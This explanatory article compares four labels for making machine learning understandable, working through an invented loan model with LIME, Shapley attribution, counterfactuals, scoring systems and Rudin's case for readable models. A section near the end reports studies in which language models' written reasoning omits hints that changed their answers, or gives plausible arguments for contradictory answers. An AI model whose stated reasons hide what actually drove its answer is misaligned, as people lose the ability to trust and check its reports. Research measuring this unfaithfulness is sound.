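# Explainable, interpretable, transparent and comprehensible machine learning: what each term aims at

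## The four labels and the words needed to compare them

Explainable AI, interpretable machine learning, transparent machine learning and comprehensible machine learning are four names for work that makes machine-learning systems understandable to people. In machine learning, a computer sets the details of a program from examples, instead of a programmer writing them by hand. The resulting programs can be very accurate but very hard to follow, which is a practical problem when they make decisions about people. The four names overlap, and many authors use them as synonyms. However, they tend to refer to different aims, so someone who asks for one kind of understanding may well receive another.

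Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from an automated credit-scoring system that refuses a loan to an applicant, who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair and what would change it. Other people may have different questions about the model. A new risk manager at the lender wants to know how it scores people in general. An auditor asks which past loans, which procedure and whose choices produced its weights. A trainee loan officer wants to learn whatever pattern it has picked up about borrowers and apply that pattern to the next file without the computer. Each of these requests fits one label better than the other three.

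| Label | What it delivers | Who usually asks |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | An answer to a question about a decision: why did the lender refuse me? | The applicant, or the staff member who has to answer the applicant |
| Interpretable machine learning (IML) | An understanding of how the model turns inputs into scores | Developers, risk managers |
| Transparent machine learning | An account of how people built the model and where its weights came from | Auditors, regulators |
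| Comprehensible machine learning | A result that people can grasp and use themselves | Trainees, specialists in the subject |

There is some evidence that practitioners recognise the first two rows. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing systems. Ten tied explainability to a model's output, and ten tied interpretability to its inner workings. Yet seven of the 15 also said that the two words are interchangeable. The sample is small, and the interviewers warn against generalising from it.

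Many authors use these terms differently from the table. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) includes accounts of how a model is trained under explainable AI, which would move the auditor's request to the first row. Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, use "comprehensible AI" as an umbrella term for both XAI and IML. They also associate transparency with experts who explore a model and comprehensibility with the people its decisions affect, which would put the refused applicant in the last row. The table uses "comprehensible" more narrowly, for learning whose results people can understand and use.

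### The loan model

One small credit model can carry all four requests. It is invented: no lender uses it, and no data stand behind its numbers. It takes three facts about an applicant, namely yearly income in thousands, the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on existing debts) and the number of missed payments on record. It combines them into a score, z:

z = −1.0 + 0.04 × income − 3.0 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

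A second formula turns the score into a probability of repayment, which always lies between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The lender approves the loan if the probability is 0.5 or more, which happens exactly when z is zero or more.

The applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment. Income adds 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 to the score, the debt ratio subtracts 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the missed payment subtracts 0.8. Adding the starting value of −1.0 gives z = −1.7. The probability of repayment is about 0.15, and the lender refuses.

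Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists it among the inherently interpretable models, those that people can read without further tools. This makes it an easy example, and some of the terms below only matter for harder cases. It therefore helps to imagine that the lender later replaces the formula with a neural network, a model that chains together many simple calculations, each with its own weights.

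### Terms for models and explanations

A *model* is the rule that turns inputs into an output, here the two formulas together. A *parameter* is a number inside the model that training sets. The loan model's four parameters are the starting value and the three weights. The lender chose the cut-off of 0.5, so it is not a parameter, and an applicant who thinks it too strict is objecting to the lender's policy, not to anything the computer derived from data.

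*Training* is the procedure that finds the parameters. For the loan model, it would compare the model's probabilities with the known outcomes of past loans and adjust the four numbers until the match stopped improving. The finished formula contains no record of this process. A weight of −0.8 looks the same whether it came from 200,000 loans or 200, and whether the borrowers lived through a boom or a recession, so the auditor's request needs records from outside the model. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of transparency on this point, requiring that the designer be able to describe and motivate the processes that extract parameters from training data.

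A *black box* is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose working is hidden or too complex to follow. The loan model is hidden from an applicant who sees only a web form and a refusal, though anyone at the lender can read it. A large neural network can be a black box even to its builders, who can see every number in it. Disclosing a model therefore removes the secrecy but does little about the complexity. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a widely used image classifier with about 50 million parameters, which carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Printing them all would, as the paper points out, be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it.

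Methods for dealing with complexity fall into two broad groups. *By-design* methods restrict the model from the start so that people can read it as it is, like the loan model with its three inputs and one weight for each. *Post hoc* methods analyze a finished model without changing it. If the lender used a neural network instead, an analyst could resubmit the applicant's file many times with small changes, record how the probability moved, and fit a short formula to the results. LIME, one of the best-known post hoc methods, works roughly like this.

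Zhong observes that post hoc analysis can be useful even when the inside of a model is open to view, and that someone still has to communicate the result of a readable model. If a lender sent the two formulas to the refused applicant, it would disclose everything, but many applicants would still not understand why they were refused.

An account is *local* if it concerns one decision and *global* if it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For example, "income added 1.6 to this applicant's score and the debt ratio subtracted 1.5" is a local account, while "each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.8" is a global one. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the local example of why a system classified a particular picture as a car. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) gives the global example of how a network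 converts raw pixels, layer by layer, into a decision about which digit an image shows.

In the loan model, local and global accounts are similar because the same weights apply to everybody. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on everything else in the file, so an accurate account of one refusal may be wrong about the next. Analysts sometimes build a global account from local ones. Roscher and colleagues describe a project that grouped large numbers of heat maps, each marking the parts of one image that contributed to one decision, because reading them one by one took too long.

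*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* (2022) adds that the explanation has to match the model's behaviour, not just its predictions. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused the application because of the missed payment. The rule behind the letter, "refuse anyone who has missed a payment", gives the right outcome for this applicant. But without the missed payment the score would have been −0.9 and the probability about 0.29, and the lender would still have refused. An applicant who believed the letter might wait for the record to clear, apply again with the same income and debts, and be refused again.

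The specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed named faithfulness and ease of understanding among the main marks of a useful explanation. The letter was easy to understand but not faithful. Even a faithful explanation does not guarantee a good model, since it may accurately describe a badly trained one.

All of these terms can be framed in two ways. In a *task-oriented framing*, an explanation succeeds if it helps a person ask, decide or do what they need to. In a *process-oriented framing*, it succeeds if it gives a true account of how a result or a model came about. The trainee's request is closer to the first framing, and the auditor's is closer to the second.

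### Properties and research fields

Some of the confusion arises because each label names both a property of systems and a field of research. Schwalbe and Finzel separate the two in their glossary. They define interpretability, transparency and comprehensibility as properties, XAI as the area of research concerned with explaining an AI system's decision, and IML as the area concerned with creating interpretable systems.

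Everyday usage is looser. A bank that advertises "explainable AI" may run a model that its staff can read, or it may run an unreadable one and explain its output with a post hoc method from the XAI literature. Both are fair uses of the label, but they give a refused applicant different grounds for confidence. The label also covers research on models that nobody has managed to explain well.

Even as the name of a property, a label can attach to different things. A property of the model is one candidate and a property of the explanation is another. *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* notes that a deep neural network, which is not an interpretable model, can still do better than a logistic regression on the interpretability of its explanations. This is less odd than it sounds: a regression with 300 inputs is readable in principle and exhausting in practice, while a post hoc method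 might condense a network's decision into three lines. (Whether the three lines are faithful is a separate matter.)

Roscher and colleagues apply the term "transparency" to the whole approach, including the design choices and the learning algorithm. They consider a neural network transparent in one respect, because anyone can write down its structure mathematically, but often not in another, because its designers may have chosen the number and size of its layers by rule of thumb. Zhong defines five separate capacities, including the interpretability of the data, of the model and of the explanation itself. For the loan model, the interpretability of the data would depend on whether people know what counts as a "missed payment", which they could not learn by inspecting the weights.

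Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, report that XAI researchers increasingly think explainability varies with context, audience and purpose and doubt that it is a single property that can be measured directly. Nyrup and Robinson see a risk of miscommunication because the field spans many disciplines and has no overarching definition of explainability. If explainability varies in this way, "Is the loan model explainable?" is an incomplete question, because a risk manager could follow the formula in a minute while the applicant may need a different kind of answer.

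### Where the labels came from

The wish to follow a computer's reasoning is older than any of the four labels. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed systems that would work on statements in a formal language that people could also read. Expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, later made explanation a practical feature. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* recounts that early systems such as MYCIN, which identified bacteria and recommended antibiotics, could supply a trace of their inference steps as the basis for explanation. Comprehensibility became a goal for learning programs in the 1980s, in symbolic learning, where the program produces rules or descriptions instead of numerical weights. Ryszard Michalski wanted its results to resemble what a human expert might write, and Donald Michie ranked comprehensibility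 alongside predictive accuracy. Later definitions of machine learning tended to keep only accuracy, which was much easier to measure.

The abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues, but it spread through a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its aim as systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. It set out to answer users' questions, such as "Why did you do that?" and "How do I correct an error?", which Gunning (2017) lists in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications in the Scopus database and found that interest in techniques for explaining models took hold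 across the research community only from 2017. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gave companies a legal reason to be interested too. The older words stayed in use and picked up new meanings. In 2019 Barredo Arrieta and colleagues still followed Michalski in defining comprehensibility by how a learning algorithm represents what it has learned. A year later Bruckert and colleagues used the word for a framework that includes both XAI and IML.

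## Explainable AI: answering a person's question about a decision

Explainable AI starts from a person's question. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, define explainability as giving insights to a particular audience to meet a need. Meeting the refused applicant's need takes four steps: the applicant asks a question, somebody works out exactly what it means, a method computes an answer, and the applicant understands it. Most technical work concerns the third step, but the others can fail too.

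Not every true reply is an explanation. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They compare this to a parent telling a child "because I said so", which gives a reason but no insight. In their view, a reason becomes a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. The letter that gave the missed payment as the only reason for the refusal was relevant, but it left the applicant worse prepared to apply again.

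### Making the question precise

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that XAI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He sorts explanatory questions into three classes by the reasoning they require:

- *What* questions ask what happened. Answering them may mean inferring unobserved events from observed ones.
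- *How* questions ask how it came about. Answering them means simulating a change to see whether the event still happens. Miller puts "what if" questions here.
- *Why* questions are the hardest in his scheme, because they require undoing what happened and imagining alternative causes.

For a credit model, the line between how and why is thinner than this suggests, since anyone with access can rerun the model on a different file. The harder part is knowing which alternative the applicant has in mind. Miller's central point is that why-questions are *contrastive*: people ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls what happened the *fact* and what the person expected instead the *foil*. The applicant's "why did you refuse me?" has several possible foils, and Miller reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that separates them:

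- Why did you refuse me, rather than approve me?
- Why did you refuse me, when you approved my neighbour?
- Why did you refuse me now, when you approved me two years ago?

A good answer to one question about a loan refusal may be useless for another. "Your debt ratio was 0.5" doesn't explain why a neighbour with the same ratio was approved. If the applicant asks why they were approved two years ago but refused now, the answer may have nothing to do with them, because the lender may have changed its model.

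A decision is easier to explain when the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, is known, because the explainer only needs to give the differences between the two cases. But people often leave the foil unstated. Treating the question as "why this rather than not this?" doesn't help much, because answering it requires giving all the causes. Miller adds that people expect one or two selected causes, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and treat explanation as part of a conversation.

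Designers have tried to list the questions in advance. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (not the Miller cited above) built a question bank with nine categories and matched the categories to methods (2020). The table applies these categories to the loan model.

| Question type | Loan version | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score people in general? | Overall feature weights, or a small set of rules that approximates the model |
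| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Feature weights for this decision, local rules, similar past cases |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me? | Features or example files that would change the result |
| What if | What if I earned 50? | A rerun with the changed input |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | The smallest changes that reach approval |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the refusal? | The range of changes that leave the result alone |
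| Input, output, performance | What data did the lender use, what does the score mean, how often is it wrong? | Descriptive information about the system |

The team then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM. Why and why-not questions often ranked at the top, and performance questions repeatedly ranked at the bottom. Counterfactual questions also ranked low, though few commercial products offered such answers at the time, and users may not ask for something they have never seen. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fell into the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 included questions about how a system changes over time, what a term means and how other people fared.

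These results come from designers at one company describing their users, and the question bank began with the questions that existing methods could answer. The bank still influenced later work. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a procedure for choosing methods, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied and extended the bank, focusing on lay users and subject specialists.

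### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model, including those that nobody can read. Suppose the lender now uses a neural network, f. LIME looks for a simple model, g, that behaves like f for files close to the applicant's file, x. Its objective is:

explanation of x = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

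π measures how close another file is to x. L measures how unfaithful g is to f by adding up the squared gaps between their outputs, with more weight on files close to x. Without this term, the method could return a g that is short but wrong. Ω is the complexity of g, such as the number of features it uses, and leaving it out could make g as unreadable as the network.

The procedure has six steps:

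1. Describe the case in terms a person understands. For a text, this can be which words are present; for the loan file, it is the three facts about the applicant.
2. Make many altered copies of the case.
3. Run each copy through f and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
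5. Select a small number of features, then fit their weights so that g matches the recorded outputs as well as possible.
6. Show the person those weights.

With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image classifier.

If the network behaved exactly like the loan formula, and the copies stayed very close to the applicant's file, LIME would estimate that each extra thousand of income raises the probability of repayment by about half a percentage point. That is accurate near an income of 40. But an applicant who extended the line to a probability of 0.5 would conclude that approval needs an income of about 106. Under the formula, 82.5 is enough, because the probability climbs faster as it approaches 0.5.

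The method has also been useful to developers for checking their models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which developers could not have learned from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

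Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form. An analyst can at least use the altered copies to estimate how far the explanation departs from the model, and report the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty, which the list of weights does not show.

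### Shapley attribution: sharing out a difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's settings, such as the closeness weights, were rules of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. The features are the members and the model's output is the payoff. The share of feature i is:

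φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction makes the result an average over all possible orders of adding the features.

This requires a value for the unknown features. SHAP uses an expected value over the data. For the loan model, it is simpler to compare the applicant with one reference applicant, who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.3 and no missed payments. The reference applicant's score is −1.0 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, which the lender approves. The refused applicant's score is −1.7, so there is a difference of −2.2 to share out:

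- Income: 0.04 × (40 − 60) = −0.8
- Debt ratio: −3.0 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.6
- Missed payment: −0.8 × (1 − 0) = −0.8

The order doesn't affect each factor's contribution to the score, because the score is a plain sum. It does affect each factor's contribution to the fall in probability from 0.62 to 0.15. The higher debt ratio lowers the probability by about 15 percentage points if it comes first and by about 10 if it comes last. Averaged over all six orders, income and the missed payment account for 17 points each and the debt ratio for 13.

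Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only this rule meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not shrink when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. The proof is an advantage over LIME, but it does not settle which reference to use. In the previous section's local account, income added 1.6 to the score compared with someone who earns nothing, but it subtracts 0.8 compared with the reference applicant. Both figures are correct. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature, from 8 for the loan model to more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical and analysts usually approximate it.

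### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explanations that can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. A counterfactual explanation states what the result would have been if certain inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal the model's internal logic, which Wachter and colleagues see as a practical advantage whatever the law on a right to explanation turns out to require.

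For the refused applicant, two counterfactuals reach the threshold exactly:

- An income of 82.5, with nothing else changed: −1.0 + 3.3 − 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.
- A debt ratio of 0.2 and no missed payment, with income still at 40: −1.0 + 1.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.

Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible, but there is no obvious way to compare an extra 42.5 thousand of income with a cleared payment record. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and often prefer several diverse counterfactuals to the single closest one. They also suggest considering which facts a person can change. The applicant may find it easier to pay down debts and wait for the missed payment to leave the record than to more than double their income.

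A counterfactual describes only how the model's decision would change if its inputs were different. An applicant who reaches an income of 82.5 by taking a second job may pass the threshold without becoming more likely to repay, and may still fail it if the lender retrains the model in the meantime.

### Different questions, different answers

The three methods explain the same refusal to the applicant in three different ways, even though the model is only one line long. LIME shows what changes the probability for files like the applicant's, Shapley attribution shows why the applicant scored lower than a particular other applicant, and the counterfactual shows what would have led to approval.

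These kinds of explanation are easy to confuse. In the Shapley account, income and the missed payment have equal weight, at −0.8 each, but a high enough income would change the decision by itself, while clearing the missed payment would not. Neither would lowering the debt ratio to zero, which would leave the score at −0.2. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue more generally that explaining a prediction is a different task from explaining a decision, and that a feature with a large weight may not affect the decision at all. A refused applicant cannot tell from the weights alone whether changing one feature would be enough, or whether even changing several would fail.

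Their own method looks for a set of inputs whose replacement changes the decision, where replacing any smaller subset would not. Replacing an input can mean substituting a default value. If the defaults come from the reference applicant, replacing any one or two inputs does not get the loan approved (income and the missed payment together come closest, at −0.1). The explanation is then all three facts together. This and "an income of 82.5" are both counterfactual explanations of the same decision, but they differ because they allow different changes.

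The person still has to take the answer in. Miller argues that presenting a list of causes is only *attribution*, and that explanation also involves a transfer of knowledge between two parties. One of the practitioners whom Liao and colleagues interviewed worked on sales forecasts for clothing. LIME could attribute a poor forecast to a boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, and the static output could not tell her. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, describe static explanations as still predominant, though interest in interactive ones is growing. They also separate measures of the explanation itself from measures of its effects on people, such as trust and task performance. (Whether explanations lead to better decisions is a further question, which needs tests of its own.)

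### When the answer is unfaithful

A post hoc method produces an approximation, and the recipient usually cannot see where it stops working. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to scientific models like Newtonian physics, which work well within a domain and fail outside it. They consider the approximations useful to experts who know the limits but potentially misleading to lay users who do not. The applicant who extends the LIME line to an income of 106 mistakenly uses an approximation outside its domain. Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead.

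Faithfulness and persuasion can also conflict. Miller notes that a convincing explanation might sometimes generate more trust than the true cause would. This principle seems dangerous to us for a lender, which has an interest in applicants accepting its refusals.

It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out that some measures compare an explanation with the model's true feature importances, which are typically unknown for a black box, while others involve retraining the model without certain features, which an outsider cannot do. They also cite earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP explanations can be unstable and can be deliberately manipulated.

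### The disagreement problem

Analysts often respond by running several methods and comparing the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always do this. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

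The interviewees did not mind different numbers, since 24 of the 25 thought that the values from different methods were not comparable anyway. They minded different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) and a different order (18). Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

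feature agreement = (number of shared features in the two top-k lists) / k

In the loan model, the two largest contributions to the applicant's score are income (+1.6) and the debt ratio (−1.5) when measured from zero, but income (−0.8) and the missed payment (−0.8) when measured from the reference applicant. With k = 2, feature agreement is 0.5, and the one shared feature, income, has opposite signs. Both accounts are still faithful to the model. Disagreement therefore does not always mean that a method has failed, since the analyst may have asked two different questions without noticing.

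When two explanations of a complex model's decision conflict, one or both may be wrong. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight models and found that they often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. The samples are small, but a refused applicant would be in a much weaker position than these data scientists to resolve such a conflict.

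*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed changing the model instead of choosing between the explanations. It makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This could spare an analyst some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so we would not treat higher agreement as evidence of faithfulness without a separate check.

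### Reasons that language models give

A language model can give its reasons in plain English without any of these methods. If the lender asked one to assess the applicant's file, the reply would probably be easier to read than any list of weights. But the model generates the stated reasons just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that they match what produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark about what an expert believed. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on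 average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the comparison, so that answering "yes" both times or "no" both times could not be right. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both versions, with a plausible-looking argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

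The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not directly comparable. The hint experiment counts only cases in which a known influence changed the answer, while the reversal experiment detects only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the method still does. A lender could remove the missed payment from the file and run the language model again to check whether the decision depends on the facts cited in the model's stated reasons.

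## Interpretable machine learning: understanding how a model operates

The new risk manager at the lender wants to know how the loan model scores applicants in general, including future ones. Interpretable machine learning is the usual term for this kind of understanding, but researchers use it in three ways. In the strict sense, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defends, it means building models that people can read as they are. Many others use it for any method that helps people understand a model, including post hoc methods such as LIME. Researchers who study large neural networks also use *mechanistic interpretability* to mean working out what a trained network computes internally.

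### Reading the loan model

The loan formula translates into statements about *odds*, the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. In a logistic regression the odds equal e^z, so adding to the score multiplies the odds:

- One more missed payment multiplies them by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.
- An extra 10,000 of income multiplies them by e^(0.4), or about 1.49.
- A debt ratio that is higher by 0.1 multiplies them by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

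These figures hold for every applicant, although the effect on the probability varies. One more missed payment would lower the refused applicant's probability from about 0.15 to 0.08, while a first missed payment would lower the reference applicant's from 0.62 to 0.43.

The risk manager can also question the rule before anyone applies it. An income of 200 adds 8 to the score, enough to offset ten missed payments, which the lender may not want. The manager can see this without any applicant's file or extra software.

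A model gets harder to read as inputs are added. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a classic estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, plus or minus two. A formula with 300 inputs far exceeds that number. This is one reason Zachary Lipton, who distinguishes several levels of transparency, doubts that linear models are interpretable as a class.

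Interactions between inputs make even small models harder to understand. Suppose the lender decides that missed payments matter less for people with high incomes, and adds the term 0.01 × income × missed payments. One missed payment now changes the score by −0.6 at an income of 20, by −0.4 at 40 and not at all at 80. Above 80 it counts in the applicant's favour. The weight of −0.8 by itself now describes the effect of a missed payment only for applicants with no income. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs to check for interactions.

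Correlated inputs can make individual weights meaningless. If the lender also records monthly income, a weight of 0.04 on yearly income gives exactly the same scores as −0.04 on yearly income plus 0.96 on monthly income. Someone who read only the −0.04 would conclude that the model penalises high earners. Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, but when the correlation is strong, many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) lists dependent features among the field's open challenges.

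### Building a scoring system

*Scoring systems* restrict the model further, usually to a few yes-or-no facts, each worth a small whole number of points, so that people can add up the score by hand. Criminologists were using them by the 1920s, and they are common in medicine. Experts have usually chosen the points by judgement or by rounding the weights of a regression.

Rounding can ruin a model. The loan model's weights round to −1 (the starting value), 0, −3 and −1, so income drops out, the score can never reach zero, and the lender refuses everybody. Multiplying by 25 before rounding gives −25, 1, −75 and −20, which reproduces every decision exactly, but few people would want to multiply by 75 in their heads. The method of Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, searches for small numbers that still predict well:

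1. The analyst turns each input into yes-or-no facts, such as "income of 40 or less". Several cut-offs for one input allow its effect to level off or change direction.
2. The algorithm looks for an accurate model with a fixed, small number of facts and with weights between −5 and 5. It adds one fact at a time and keeps the ten best partial models at each stage.
3. It swaps single facts in and out, and keeps the alternatives whose loss (a measure of how badly a model fits) is at most 30% above that of the best model.
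4. For each model it has kept, it tries about 20 multipliers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding that does least damage. It keeps the version with the lowest loss.
5. It adds a table that converts total points into probabilities, and the user picks one of the finished models.

Liu and colleagues applied this to credit data that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition. One resulting model predicts default from seven facts. More points mean more risk, the reverse of the loan model's score.

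| Fact in the credit file | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 78 or less | 2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | 2 more |
| Average age of accounts 60 months or less | 2 |
| 85% or fewer of accounts free of late payments | 2 |
| Revolving debt at 37% of the limit or less | −2 |
| Latest credit inquiry 0 months ago, or value missing | 2 |
| Value for latest credit inquiry missing | −4 |

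A total of 0 means a 26% risk of default, 2 means 41%, 4 means 59% and 6 means 74%. Someone with a risk estimate of 65 and accounts averaging 48 months old gets 6 points if nothing else in the table applies.

A file with no value for the latest inquiry gets a net −2 points, so the model treats missing information as better than any recorded value. There may be a good reason for this, but the lender should find out what it is. The external risk estimate also appears to be a score that someone else calculated, in which case the table doesn't show how it was produced.

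*Generalised additive models* are less restrictive. They also add up one contribution per feature, but each contribution can follow a curve, which the risk manager reads from a plot. Some versions include pairs of features, drawn as contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these maps are often too irregular for anyone to interpret or check against what specialists know. His alternative limits each map to a single smooth hill or valley. On bicycle rental data, his model's typical error was 66, against about 100 for additive models without pairs and 49 to 58 for those with unrestricted pairs. On most of his other five datasets the differences were small.

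### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell in which cases.

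This applies to explanations that stand in for the model, whereas a counterfactual such as "an income of 82.5 would have changed the decision" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change differs from person to person, and because they do not help a decision-maker combine the model's output with facts outside the database.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with about 5% of forms with five. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that race mattered in the approximation,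 and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin considers this a mistake, because COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

A lender might accept all of this and still prefer a black box because it predicts better. Rudin replies that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, particularly for tabular data, where each column means something by itself. She offers several pieces of evidence:

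- A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.
- FICO told entrants in its competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes on those data.
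- In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

The comparison with COMPAS suggests that a secret model is unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about complex models. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company disclosed it. The FICO result is more relevant to lenders, though it concerns only one dataset.

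Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. When the data allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which statisticians call a large *Rashomon set*, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a likelihood, so a particular lender cannot conclude from it that such a model exists for its own data.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

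Later comparisons support much of Rudin's case on tabular data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compare several kinds of model by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Averaged over their datasets, the AUC was 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. They attribute the gap between the black boxes and the additive model to interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but weaker where complex interactions dominate.

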